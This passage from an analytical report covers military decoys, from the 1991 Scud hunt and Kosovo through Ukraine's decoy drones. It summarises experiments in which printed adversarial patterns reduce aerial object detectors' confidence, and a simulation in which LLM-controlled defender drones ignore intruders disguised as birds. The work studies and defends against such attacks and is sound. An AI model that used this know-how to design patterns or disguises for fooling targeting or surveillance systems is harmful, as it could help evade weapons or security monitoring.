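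The Survey also gives good reasons to think that the hunt would have failed even without decoys. According to a passage that PBS reproduces, aircrews saw 42 launches but could locate the target well enough to attack it in only eight cases. Late in 1990, before the war, the US Air Force had flown strike aircraft at night against a real Scud launcher, which was "virtually impossible to find" even though the crews had its precise coordinates. In Iraq they usually had much less information. More than 80% of launches took place at night, and the Iraqi launcher crews avoided radio. A launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes, so an aircraft arriving then would have to search 78 square miles.

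The decoys may have been most useful after the strikes. For the first ten days, apparent kills and convincing videos made the hunt look successful, which delayed the discovery that it wasn't. On the opening night, Iraq's fixed launch sites similarly drew attention and bombs while the mobile launchers were already in hiding.

The hunt may still have reduced Iraq's launch rate, which fell from 4.7 missiles a day in the first week to 1.5 a day afterwards, although it rose somewhat towards the end. Launcher crews who expect an attack have to hide more and fire less. Analysts of Iran's missile launchers in 2026 have the same difficulty telling destroyed launchers from hidden ones.

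### Kosovo, 1999

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Serbian forces from expelling Kosovo's Albanians. The alliance won, but a dispute began almost at once about how much of the Yugoslav army its aircraft had hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) sets out the competing counts:

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
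|---|---|---|---|
| US defence leaders, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

These figures measure different things. NATO counted vehicles that its aircraft had hit, including damaged ones. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that Newsweek took its numbers from a working draft by the team that had searched for wrecks on the ground. A British minister's answer in Hansard (2000) gives the ground count for the first column as 26 wrecks (14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns). Newsweek's 14 therefore seems to leave out the guns, which NATO's 93 includes.

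NATO's assessors reviewed almost 2,000 mission reports and accepted a hit only if a second source supported the pilot's account, such as cockpit video, a satellite image or a forward air controller. About half of the reports failed this test. According to The Independent, the team found wrecks for 26 of the 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns and accepted another 67 on other evidence. It judged 19 to be duplicate reports, could not confirm 60, and identified nine as strikes on decoys.

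Assessors identified decoys as the targets in nine of the 181 strikes, or 5%, but this may understate the decoys' success because it counts only the ones they recognised. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 38%. Some of the 67 accepted hits could have been on decoys too, because a wooden tank that fools a pilot is likely to look real in the cockpit camera's footage. Calculating the false-target rate, f, from the share of strikes that hit decoys also requires knowing how many decoys the Serbs had put out.

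Rebecca Grant, an Air Force consultant on the campaign who later wrote *True Blue*, argues that the ground search came too late. The Serbs had until 20 June to leave and about a hundred heavy transporters to take damaged tanks with them, and the search began only in early July. But the ground team found no drag marks. Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, reported that NATO officers had logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving in the first stage of the withdrawal alone. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, estimated that there had been 350 tanks in Kosovo.

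Yugoslavia also declared its weapons every year under a regional arms-control agreement. Its declared stock of tanks fell by only nine, from 1,025 in January 1999 to 1,016 in January 2000. Nine can't be an exact count of losses, since the searchers had found 14 wrecked tanks. Yugoslavia may have replaced some or reported the wrong number. Still, the declarations fit a modest number of destroyed tanks much better than a large one, though they could include damaged vehicles that had returned to service.

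Phil Haun flew 28 combat missions over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft and returned in 2010 to check his reports at six of his strike sites. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) reports that witnesses confirmed the strikes in which he had seen the target itself. They remembered a missile hitting a self-propelled gun as the gun left a village, and said that the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away other damaged vehicles. His account was wrong about a long metal building, which he had taken for a barn with armour inside because there were military earthworks and muddy vehicle tracks nearby. Haun calls his evidence anecdotal and biased, partly because unexploded bombs kept him away from the areas where the Serbs had placed many decoys.

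Serbian decoys drew some strikes. They included fake tanks made of black logs on old lorry wheels and a plastic-sheeting bridge, 300 metres from a real one, that NATO "destroyed" many times, according to The Independent. The bridge is a stronger case than most because the real target was close by and NATO kept attacking the fake.

Decoys were only one of several things that protected the army as a whole. Pilots generally stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid missiles and guns, and had to identify targets positively to avoid killing the people they were protecting. Clouds covered at least half the sky 72% of the time. The Serbs could also hide their tanks and drive between villages in civilian cars, because no ground army was forcing them to fight. Haun argues that the number of wrecked tanks is therefore a poor measure of air power. A low count might mean that crews hid their tanks for fear of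 air attack. In Kosovo, keeping tanks in hiding did little for the Albanians, since the Serbs could expel them without tanks.

### Aircraft as bait

Decoys can also expose air defences. Radar-guided missile batteries are hardest to attack while their radars are off. When a crew turns on its radar to engage a decoy, the attacker can record the signal, locate the battery and hit it.

On 9 June 1982, Israel sent unmanned decoys towards Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The batteries switched on their radars and fired. Israeli forces then attacked with radar-homing missiles, artillery and aircraft. By the usual account, they destroyed 17 of 19 batteries that day without losing an aircraft. These figures come largely from Israeli claims, and no neutral team surveyed the sites.

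Even if the numbers are right, the decoys don't explain all of them. Syria had moved missiles into the valley in 1981, which gave Israel a year to photograph the positions and study the radars. Many batteries stayed in place, and Israel jammed Syrian communications during the attack. The decoys probably helped with the timing by getting crews to transmit and use up missiles just before the strike.

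In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan converted Antonov An-2 biplanes, a Soviet design from the 1940s, to fly without pilots and sent them over Armenian positions for the same purpose. When air-defence crews fired, surveillance drones could locate them, and armed drones or loitering munitions could attack them. Open-source analysts counted Armenian losses from photographs and videos, many of them released by Azerbaijan's defence ministry. The footage is good evidence that drones destroyed air-defence vehicles, but it rarely shows how the operators found each one, and it doesn't show how many biplanes flew over without drawing fire.

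Many of the Armenian systems were also old and had trouble detecting or reaching Azerbaijan's drones even without biplanes to distract them. The conversion was probably cheap and useful, but nobody can say how many of the kills it produced.

Defenders can counter bait by holding fire. Serbian missile crews kept their radars off much of the time in 1999 and many batteries survived, but a battery with its radar off shoots down few aircraft. Bait can therefore help the attacker even when the defender doesn't fire at it, but only if real attackers sometimes follow. Otherwise the defender can safely ignore everything.

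### Principles of deception

NATO's doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, is to find out what the enemy already believes and reinforce it, because that is easier than changing the belief. American manuals call this Magruder's principle. The Allies used it before the Normandy landings, when they invented an army in south-east England to reinforce German commanders' expectation of an invasion at Calais.

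The British lights used the same principle on a smaller scale. When a German aircraft came close to a Q site, the operators switched off the red obstruction lights and left the runway lights on. To a pilot who expected airfields to black out when warned, the site would look like a real one doing so a little too slowly. Haun's barn shows that expectations can mislead even when no one is trying to deceive. Haun had heard the day before about armour hidden in a large building, went looking for similar buildings and found one.

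A second principle is to coordinate decoys with real activity. American doctrine calls for central planning so that every unit presents the same story, and for timing that gives the enemy long enough to collect the false evidence, analyse it and act. K sites looked lifeless on their own. Dummy aircraft worked better on real airfields that squadrons had temporarily left, because ground crews and lorries were still moving there. Dummies at Manston, Lympne and Eastchurch drew 11 attacks. At one Q site, rockets pulled navigation lights along a cable to imitate landing aircraft, and a German intruder attacked on the first night.

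The Air Historical Branch distinguishes decoys that protect a particular target from displays meant to mislead the enemy about a plan. Coordination matters more for the displays, because if the enemy sees through part of one, the whole scheme fails and may reveal the real plan. When the enemy recognises a protective decoy, only the target beside it loses protection. Misleading displays also work only if the enemy sees them, and the history suggests that a side with complete control of the air may therefore have to let some enemy reconnaissance aircraft through.

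Decoys also need only enough fidelity to fool their observer. Q sites didn't need buildings because nobody could see them at night. Robitaille (2025), writing for the European army organisation Finabel, draws on the US Army's 1999 camouflage manual, FM 20-3, for three conditions that decoys should meet: fidelity, placement and cost. Some Serbian decoys failed because of their placement. Even an inflatable bridge that looks perfect isn't convincing where there are no roads. The manual also cites American trials in which decoys and camouflage reduced attacks on the correct targets.

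The joint manual also describes Jones's dilemma, named after the British scientist R. V. Jones. Deception becomes harder as the enemy gains more independent sources of information, because each must support the same story. Controlling more of those sources makes a deception more convincing but also costs more.

### How far Whaley's cases go

Much of this doctrine draws on the work of Barton Whaley, an American researcher who collected more than a hundred battles and campaigns since 1914 in *Stratagem*, a 1969 study. For each, he asked whether the attacker had used deception, whether the victim was surprised, and whether the surprise concerned the place, time, strength, intention or style of the attack. Most of the major surprises involved deception, which usually worked when commanders used it.

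The collection is good evidence that deception can fool competent commanders who have had warnings. It is weaker evidence of how often deception works, because Whaley could only use cases that left a historical record. Suppose commanders try 200 deceptions and half succeed. If historians record 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, the record will contain 90 successes and 30 failures, so the success rate will appear to be 75% instead of 50%. The true recording rates are unknown, but a ruse that failed because the enemy never noticed it is easy to leave out of a history.

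Commanders who used deception may also have been better at other things. They had time to plan, kept secrets and often chose when to attack, which makes surprise more likely even without deception. Ryan and Singer quote Whaley's remark that armies had practised deception "intermittently and idiosyncratically". If so, his cases over-represent unusual commanders and staffs. Many also come from the same few wars, so they aren't independent tests.

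Another problem is that Whaley studied whole operations, in which a false radio network, a double agent and a field of dummy tanks might all support one story. An operation can succeed even if the enemy never looks at the tanks. His success rate therefore can't stand in for f, the chance that a weapon takes a particular decoy for a target, and it doesn't show whether the tanks cost less than the weapons they drew.

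### What transfers to machine observers

Matching a decoy's fidelity to its observer is the principle that transfers most easily to autonomous weapons, although people may judge the match poorly. A dummy that fools an inspector at 25 yards could still lack a feature that a classifier relies on and that a crude shape might have. The builder needs to test the decoy against the kind of sensor the weapon uses and, ideally, its software.

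Placement and signs of activity may matter less when a decoy faces a weapon that makes one pass and examines each object separately. The weapon's software might mistake a decoy bridge with no road, or a decoy launcher with no crew, for a real one. But a planner often chooses the search area from days of satellite images, and may recognize a decoy that shows no activity. Software that compares images over time could also detect that nothing has moved.

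Magruder's principle changes more, because a weapon has no beliefs about where the enemy will invade. The nearest equivalents are its list of targets, the images in its training data and its threshold for accepting a match. A deceiver who learns these can exploit them, but the commander's prejudices will help only if they affected the choice of list or area. The manuals also advise exploiting people's tendency to get used to gradual change. This won't work on a fixed classifier, which treats the hundredth image the same way as the first.

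Some of the British decoys' success depended on a human weakness that drones lack: crews bombed an apparent airfield because they were afraid of the guns around the real target. The decoys also benefited when crews got lost, ran short of fuel or had a poor view, and drones can still have these problems.

Drones may adapt to decoys faster and more uniformly than bomber crews did. Turner's department varied its decoy lighting from site to site so that German crews couldn't learn one pattern. Those crews differed in skill and caution, so they would have learned unevenly. If a drone maker identifies a decoy and sends an update to every drone, all decoys of that design could stop working at once.

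Bait could work well against automated air defences, since a system set to engage anything that matches a threat will reveal itself unless its designers have programmed it to wait. Mobility protects a target whatever the observer's psychology. A Scud launcher that had driven away was safe from a pilot who knew exactly where it had been, and it would have been safe from an autonomous weapon with the same information and no better means of searching.

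## Controlled tests on aircrews and image-recognition software

A controlled test can measure what each side hides in a war, because the experimenters know which objects are real. They can count how often an observer accepts a real target (h in the cost formula) and how often the same observer accepts a false one (f). The observers in the older American trials were aircrews. Recent experiments usually test software instead, and most of them measure only h.

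### Aircrew trials and two untraceable figures

According to FM 20-3, the camouflage manual, decoys greatly reduced the number of attacks by aircrews on the real target in American trials of the 1980s and 1990s.

The claim gives no value for f, because "greatly" is imprecise and the count of correct attacks doesn't show what the crews did instead. They may have bombed the decoys, overlooked the target because of its camouflage, or held their fire because they weren't sure what they were looking at. All three lower the number of correct attacks, but only bombing a decoy uses up a weapon. Test-range conditions could also make decoys look either less or more effective than they would be in war. Crews can take a longer look because nobody is shooting at them, but bombing a dummy also has no serious consequences for them.

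Articles about decoys often repeat the claims that decoys improve survivability by 40% and that three decoys for each real asset make the enemy use 70% more munitions and halve the damage. Neither claim can be traced to a trial with a published method, so neither should count as a measurement.

These claims are also hard to interpret. An improvement of 40% could mean that survival rises from 50% to 70%, or from 50% to 90%. The second claim is consistent with very different rates of mistaking decoys for real targets. With three decoys per target, an attacker that fires at everything it takes for real uses 70% more munitions if it accepts decoys about a quarter as often as real targets, which would be fairly ordinary for a decoy. If the attacker has a fixed number of shots, the damage halves when it accepts decoys a third as often. If it fires 70% more weapons and still does only half the damage,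 each unit of damage takes 3.4 times as many weapons. That implies that it accepts decoys 80% as often as real targets, which would be remarkable.

### Printed patterns on vehicles

An object detector is software that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Users commonly ignore boxes that score below 0.5. To design an adversarial pattern, researchers place a random pattern on pictures of the target and have a computer adjust the pattern's colours in small steps that lower the score. They usually need a copy of the detector to do this.

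Much of the recent work builds on an Australian experiment. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patterns on the roofs of three cars, or on the ground around them, and filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone at 60 metres. They had a complete copy of the detector, a widely used model called YOLOv3, and had photographed the same street and car park beforehand. The patterns lowered average confidence by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the placement. (The paper's text puts the upper end at 85%, but the largest reduction in its results is 80%.)

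The software can still detect a car when its confidence falls. If confidence starts at 0.9 and drops by a quarter, it is still about 0.68, well above the usual threshold. Du and colleagues also didn't film any cars with a random pattern of the same size. On screen, random patterns lowered confidence by 22% to 51%, so part of the outdoor effect may have come from covering the roof, whatever the design.

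Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare three placements against the same type of detector: a pattern on the roof, three strips around the car, and two strips along its sides. On screen, the three strips lowered the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof pattern and 67% for the two strips. Random patterns in the same places lowered it by 21%, 29% and 16%. Outdoors, the roof pattern did better than the three strips. On the street it lowered confidence by 66% to 80%, while the three strips lowered it by 57% for one car and 25% for another. The two side strips have no outdoor result. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof pattern stays in view and moves with the car, whereas strips on the ground work only when they line up with it.

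The explanation is plausible, but the outdoor half of the comparison reuses earlier results. All eleven outdoor values match those of Du and colleagues to the third decimal place, the numbers of video frames match too, and the table's caption cites the 2021 paper. The two papers therefore report one outdoor experiment between them, and the finding that roofs beat strips outdoors rests on two measurements of the strips, both made in sunlight in the same street.

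A test in the Californian desert had the opposite result (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*). The researchers fixed printed patterns about 1.2 metres wide to the roof of a Jeep and laid others along its route. A drone followed the Jeep, mostly at about 120 metres, and recorded 22 video sequences. The patterns had greatly reduced the detectors' accuracy on screen, but the researchers found no frame in the drone footage in which a printed pattern worked as intended. They used four versions of one detector, none trained on pictures of the site, and judged some of the results by eye.

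The 2026 experiment with the best controls is mostly a simulation. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) generated 2,534 aerial views of three vehicles and tested adversarial roof patterns on eleven image-recognition models. There were thirteen test conditions because one model detects whatever a user describes in words, and they gave it three descriptions of a car. They also tested every vehicle with an ordinary printed design of the same size, and subtracting the failures it causes isolates the effect of the adversarial pattern.

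The adversarial pattern had little effect on object detectors beyond that of the ordinary design. The four detectors missed 3% to 7% of the vehicles they had found in the clean images when tested with the adversarial pattern, and 1% to 5% with the ordinary design. The adversarial pattern therefore added at most 2.6 percentage points. For three of the four detectors, the ordinary design accounted for more than half of the failures.

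The other seven models outline the vehicle pixel by pixel, and some of these were much more vulnerable. The pattern added 60 percentage points to the failure rate of the most vulnerable one, although that model had found only 27% of the vehicles to begin with. A failure means the outline no longer matches the vehicle well enough. A weapon may need only a rough position, so an inaccurate outline wouldn't necessarily save the vehicle.

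Shrestha and colleagues then printed the pattern at toy scale, put it on two die-cast cars and photographed each car with and without it. In the 21 pairs taken from the equivalent of the simulated heights, the detector found the car every time. After zero successes in n independent trials, the highest success rate that still fits the data at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 21, the upper limit is 13.3%. The rate in simulation was 12.1%, which is below that limit, so the pattern may work as well in print as in simulation. The photographs came from only seven camera positions. If pictures from the same position tend to give the same result, n is closer to 7 and the limit rises to 35%. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the 13.3% to full-size vehicles outdoors.

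### A detector trained to resist patterns

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, retrained a detector to find cars despite such patterns, using 780 labelled images from the street that Du and colleagues had photographed. They blacked out everything except the cars, so that the detector couldn't rely on the background, and pasted patches of random colours onto the cars. They added complete images back in for the final stage.

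Without the final stage, the detector marked many background objects as cars. Its combined score for missed and false detections, on which 1 is perfect, fell to 0.64 even on images without a pattern. The final stage brought the score back to 1.00. Making a detector harder to hide from may therefore also make it more likely to mistake decoys for real targets.

With a printed pattern on the car's roof, the original detector's average confidence was 0.01, compared with 0.38 for a detector retrained in the ordinary way and 0.75 for ARMOR. The pattern's designers didn't know about the defence. In a harder test, done only on screen, they designed one new pattern against ARMOR and a second against the detector with ordinary retraining. The other defences were built on that retrained detector and also faced the second pattern. ARMOR's confidence was 0.62, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the rest.

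Wang and colleagues tried different ways of designing the pattern, and the most effective one lowered ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48. This is just below the usual threshold, so a determined designer with a copy of the detector could still hide a good share of the cars. The printed test also had no random pattern for comparison. ARMOR did worse than the ordinary detectors when the cars looked unfamiliar. With moving toy cars that appeared blurred and carried no pattern, its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the detector with ordinary retraining.

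### Why patterns fail in print and studies disagree

The biggest problem seems to be scale. Each pixel in an aerial image averages the light from an area of ground, and that area grows as the camera moves away, so fine details blend into a single colour. If the pattern depends on those details, it stops working.

One pattern in the desert test was printed at about one-fortieth of its intended width. Hartnett and colleagues designed it on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so it represented a square 48 metres wide, but they printed it 1.2 metres wide. In one digital example, shrinking a pattern to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect. Phone photographs taken close to the prints did produce many false detections, which suggests that ink and paper weren't the main problem.

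Shrestha and colleagues found a similar dependence on height. From nearly overhead, their pattern defeated one of the outlining models in 69% of cases between 19 and 30 metres, but in only 4% between 50 and 63 metres. Colour was less of an obstacle. Their printed chart of 216 colours was on average 46% less vivid than requested, but patterns designed within this duller range did better against three models and worse against three others. Lighting also matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a pattern pasted into an image looks as though it gives off its own light, while a printed one reflects the light that falls on it.

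A pattern also has to work on more than one image. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 images. All 24 patterns succeeded, and they hid from the software almost half of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. A single pattern meant for all vehicles succeeded in 14 of the 24 images, or 10 if it had to be printable, and had little effect beyond its own edges. A striking image in a paper may therefore show a pattern made only for that image.

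These differences explain much of the disagreement between the outdoor tests:

| Study | View and target | What the designers had | Result in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 40–60 m, real cars | The exact detector and images of the site | Confidence down by 25–80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Mostly 120 m, real Jeep | The exact detectors, but no images of the site | No frame with the intended effect |
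| Shrestha and colleagues | Equivalent of 21–49 m, toy cars | The exact detector and simulated images | No car hidden in 21 pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | Street camera, real cars | The original detector and images of the site | Confidence of 0.01, or 0.75 with ARMOR |

The studies also define success differently. A fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as a success in the first study but a failure in the third. Some of the apparent agreement is also illusory, because the 2021 experiment and Woo and Lee's paper report the same outdoor measurements. Shrestha and colleagues cite the 2021 experiment as evidence that printed patterns work, then cite Woo and Lee as independent support for the view that they mostly don't.

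A printed pattern can probably weaken a detector at low altitude if the pattern's designers know the detector and have photographed the site. None of these tests shows a pattern working reliably from higher up or against unfamiliar software. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a pattern designed for YOLOv3 lowered the confidence of a newer and much smaller detector only from 0.66 to 0.55.

### Hiding a real target and creating a false one

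Most of these experiments ask whether software misses a real vehicle, so they test camouflage rather than decoys.

Decoys raise the attacker's cost per kill by making it waste weapons, which a pattern alone doesn't do. Suppose a pattern halves the chance that an attacker recognises a launcher, from 0.9 to 0.45. Without decoys, this halves the number of launchers destroyed but doesn't change the cost of each kill, because the attacker doesn't fire at launchers it fails to recognise. A pattern can, however, increase the effect of decoys. In the earlier example of 10 launchers and 30 decoys that rarely fool the attacker, the decoys multiplied the cost per kill by 1.3. If the launchers also carry the pattern, the multiplier rises to 1.6.

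The desert study came closest to testing whether a pattern can create false targets. On screen, the patterns made the detectors report many objects inside them. For the version trained on drone images, the score for avoiding false detections fell from 0.71 to 0.02, while the score for finding real vehicles fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The software still found nearly as many real vehicles as before, but mixed in with many false ones, and a field full of dummies would have a similar effect. The printed patterns did this only in close-up phone photographs. Hartnett and colleagues also didn't try to create any particular kind of false target, and a weapon looking for launchers might ignore a false detection labelled as a building.

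None of these experiments tested a detector on an inflatable launcher or a plywood tank. An ordinary dummy relies on having roughly the size and outline of the real thing, which remain visible at distances where the details of a pattern blur. It is reasonable to expect dummies to fool overhead software more reliably than patterns do, but this is a guess until someone publishes a comparison.

### Disguised boats

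An object can also deceive software by looking like something else. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) studies a port that uses cameras and radar to spot uncrewed attack boats among ordinary traffic. The work is entirely digital, with no real boats or field trials.

The first experiment tested adversarial patterns pasted onto the hulls of attack boats in photographs. Patterns designed with access to the detector itself hid 18% to 23% of the boats. Patterns designed with access only to a related model hid 18% to 29%, and the rate dropped to 5% to 8% against a different type of detector. Each percentage comes from only 33 to 37 images, so the small differences between them mean little.

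No pattern made the software label an attack boat as a harmless one in 420 attempts. The attempts reused a small set of images, so they are much weaker evidence than tests on 420 different boats would be. However, Reifschneider cites an earlier experiment in which a pattern made a detector label a car as a bus in more than 90% of trials, both on screen and in print.

Hiding a boat from the camera doesn't help much if radar still detects it, because the port can raise an alarm whenever radar tracks an object that the camera hasn't found. A boat that looks like a fishing boat or a pleasure craft is more dangerous, because both sensors then indicate an ordinary boat. Having people watch the screens may not solve this. Reifschneider cites an experiment with simulated security cameras in which two-thirds of the operators missed an obvious event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff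 did no better than novices.

The proposed answer is to check whether the boat moves like the type it appears to be. One version checks speed, and another checks closing rate, which is how quickly the distance to the protected site shrinks. Reifschneider took a week of ship-transponder records from the US coast, calculated what is normal for each type of vessel, and set limits that about 5% of harmless approaches would exceed. Reifschneider then tested the checks by replacing the last part of recorded approaches with simulated attacks.

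The closing-rate check flagged 94% to 95% of attackers that looked like recreational boats and turned straight towards the site within 4 nautical miles at 15 to 20 knots. The speed check flagged only 12% of them. Many recreational boats travel that fast, but very few do so while heading straight for a berth. At 30 knots, the speed check flagged 96% and the closing-rate check flagged 99%.

If the port responds whenever either check raises a flag, 4.9% of all harmless approaches cause a false alarm, as do 12.3% of harmless approaches by recreational boats. A port with 100 such recreational approaches a day would have about 12 false alarms a day from them, perhaps for years before a real attack. The staff might well stop taking the alarms seriously.

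An attacker can also approach at an angle, which lowers the closing rate. To stay below both limits the whole way, it would need at least 31 minutes to cover the last 6 nautical miles, so the check at least delays the attack. But a boat that turns towards the site late may arrive only about a minute after the check flags it. The transponder records are another weakness, because small boats don't have to carry a transponder and those without one may move differently from those in the data.

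On land, the same kind of check could expose a dummy launcher that never moves, so Ukrainian teams have another reason to move their dummies before a strike.

### Drones disguised as birds

The last experiment uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to decide which objects to pursue. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulates four drones defending an area against four intruders, with a bird and two civilian drones in the same airspace. For each object, the models receive a text description of its position and movement and a photograph of that kind of object.

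Without disguises, the stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, chose not to pursue an intruder in 1% of its decisions when each defender had its own model, and in 16% when one model commanded the whole team. These rates rose to 59% and 61% when the researchers replaced the intruders' photographs with pictures of real drones built from stuffed birds. Over five simulated attacks with 20 intruders in total, the defenders with their own models destroyed 4 intruders, down from 20 without disguises, and those under a single model destroyed 2, down from 14.

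The disguise was obvious in the photographs. Mechanical parts were visible, two of the four bird drones were in somebody's hand, and one stood on an office desk. Nobody had designed the images to exploit a weakness in the model. The models also had motion data that should have exposed the disguise, because the intruders often flew faster than any bird or civilian drone in the simulation could. Most of the teams were somewhat less likely to ignore the fast intruders, but they still ignored or gave low priority to 10% to 56% of them, depending on the team. Having data on both appearance and motion evidently isn't enough if nothing makes the software compare them.

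A one-sentence warning that some intruders might look like birds helped the stronger model a great deal. The share of intruders it ignored fell to 0% in one team and 25% in another, and each team destroyed 14 of the 20. The cheaper model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, still ignored 42% as commander and gave low priority to 56% in one of the other arrangements. Such a warning is also possible only if someone has anticipated the disguise.

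The undisguised version of the test also provides some evidence on false targets. A defender that hit a bird or a civilian drone was out of action. The teams with the cheaper model each lost 3 to 5 of their 20 defenders this way. Civilian drones caused 11 of the 12 losses, in effect serving as decoys. The stronger model lost no defenders this way until the intruders wore disguises.

Ullah and colleagues simplified their test a great deal. They used clear reference photographs rather than images of distant shapes from a shaky camera, and they paused the simulation while the models produced an answer, which took the stronger model almost six seconds. They also did only five runs per team. The effect of the disguise is still large enough to be convincing, at least for these models and pictures.

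### From test results to combat

Laboratory results carry over best to the battlefield when they are comparisons. The exact confidence scores in the ARMOR test are a poor guide to how a drone would perform over Ukraine, but the ranking of the defences is informative because all were tested on the same street against the same kind of attack. The lesson about ordinary designs should carry over too. If a vehicle with a printed pattern survives a drone attack, it may have survived for reasons unrelated to the pattern.

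The wartime values of h and f depend on the enemy's software, its threshold for accepting a target, and the viewing height and angle. In the most successful pattern tests, the designers had a copy of the detector. An army might sometimes be able to get one too, since the computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, but it would have to recover such a computer and redesign its patterns before the next software update.

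Most tests also score each image separately, while an approaching drone captures many images of its target. Suppose a pattern hides a vehicle in 80% of images. If the results for successive images were independent, the vehicle would have only an 11% chance of staying hidden through ten of them. Repeated images help decoys, however. Under the same assumption, a decoy that the software accepts as a target in only 10% of images would have a 65% chance of being accepted at least once in ten, which is enough to draw an attack from a weapon that strikes the first thing it accepts.

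Successive images are very similar, so the real figures would be closer to those for a single image. A weapon could also require several detections in a row before it attacks, which would make it harder to fool with decoys but easier to hide from. Whoever sets that rule has to decide whether wasting a drone on a dummy is worse than flying past a real launcher.

An army could measure much of this directly by flying captured drones, or its own, over a field of real launchers and dummies, some plain and some patterned, and recording which objects the software accepts as targets on each approach. The test would have to use the heights, angles and weather of real attacks, and the army would have to repeat it whenever the software changed.

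## Launch and interception counts: unarmed drones over Ukraine

Ukraine's air force publishes counts of how many drones Russia launches and how many Ukraine stops, so the war has produced far more data on flying decoys than any trial. The counts for December 2025 alone included about 2,000 decoys. They don't directly show how Russia would have done if it had sent only the armed drones.

### How a foam drone passes for a Shahed

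The Luneburg lens inside a Gerbera or Parodiya is a ball whose material bends radar waves more strongly towards its centre. It focuses an incoming wave onto a metal patch on the far side, which sends the wave back the way it came. An ideal lens of radius r has a radar cross-section, or apparent size on radar, of

4π³r⁴/λ²

where λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a ball 10 centimetres across returns as strong an echo as a metal sphere about a metre across. The lens's echo weakens at longer wavelengths, so in principle a decoy that looks right to one radar could look too small to another.

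The decoy also has to fly like a Shahed. Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, told the Associated Press for its November 2024 investigation *Operation False Target* that each drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude. A marksman who had shot down about a dozen drones couldn't tell the types apart by eye either. After one crashed, he learned that it contained only rags and foam.

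The electronics in a Parodiya cost no more than $200, according to an analysis by the Ukrainian group Defense Express that Kyiv Post reported. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, a Ukrainian article from July 2026, puts a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000 and an armed Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. These are outside estimates, but they suggest that Russia's decoys cost far less than the weapons they imitate. Decoys often cost almost as much as the real thing, according to *Deceptively Simple*, an article on the website Covert Shores, and then the attacker might as well send more real ones. In early 2023 Russia tried an even simpler decoy, radar reflectors hung from balloons, but it doesn't seem to have worked.

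According to the Associated Press, Russia planned the decoy drones in late 2022 and began producing them in 2024. The Russian newspaper Izvestia described the decoys as a way to make Ukraine waste ammunition before the armed drones arrived. But the marksman's foam-filled drone was one of the last in its group, so a drone's place in the formation doesn't indicate what it carries.

### Estimates of the decoys' share

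In November 2024 the Associated Press reported that decoys made up more than half of the drones attacking Ukraine, citing an anonymous person familiar with Russian drone production and Beskrestnov, the electronics expert who warned about drones going astray over Kyiv. Its companion article, *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys*, adds that decoys made up as much as 75% of the new drones from the main factory, at Alabuga in Tatarstan. The same source said the factory built about 40 unarmed drones and 10 armed ones a day, which would make decoys 80% of its output. The share in attacks could be lower because Russia also builds armed drones at a second factory in Izhevsk.

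By October 2025, Ihnat was saying that about 60% of Russia's drones were armed and 40% were decoys, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. On 8 September, official reports had started to include an approximate number of armed drones. Anokhin (2026) added up these numbers for the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, and found that decoys made up 42% of launches in October, 38% in November and 40% in December.

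The share of decoys seems to have fallen slightly in 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* reports that Russia launched 6,583 drones in April. Of these, 4,335 were armed, so 34% were decoys. Militarnyi's *OSINT* reports that Clément Molin, an independent analyst, estimated 30–40% in May, and Frontliner gave 35–40% for large attacks in July. The share may be lower on some nights now that Russia is sending many jet-powered drones. Vivdych (2026), in *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*, describes a raid in early December in which at most 25 of the 77 drones (about a third) could have been Gerberas or Parodiyas.

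None of these sources explains how the air force divides its counts between armed drones and decoys. Ihnat said in 2024 that it couldn't identify a drone's type in flight, so the figure probably depends partly on wreckage. The nightly numbers also look like rough estimates. The figure for the night of 5–6 December 2025 was 300 armed drones out of 653, which makes 54% decoys. With 50 more or 50 fewer armed drones, the decoys' share would be 46% or 62%. The apparent fall from more than half in 2024 to about 40% in 2025 could therefore reflect a change in Russian tactics, a change in how people estimated the share, or both.

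### How decoys distort interception rates

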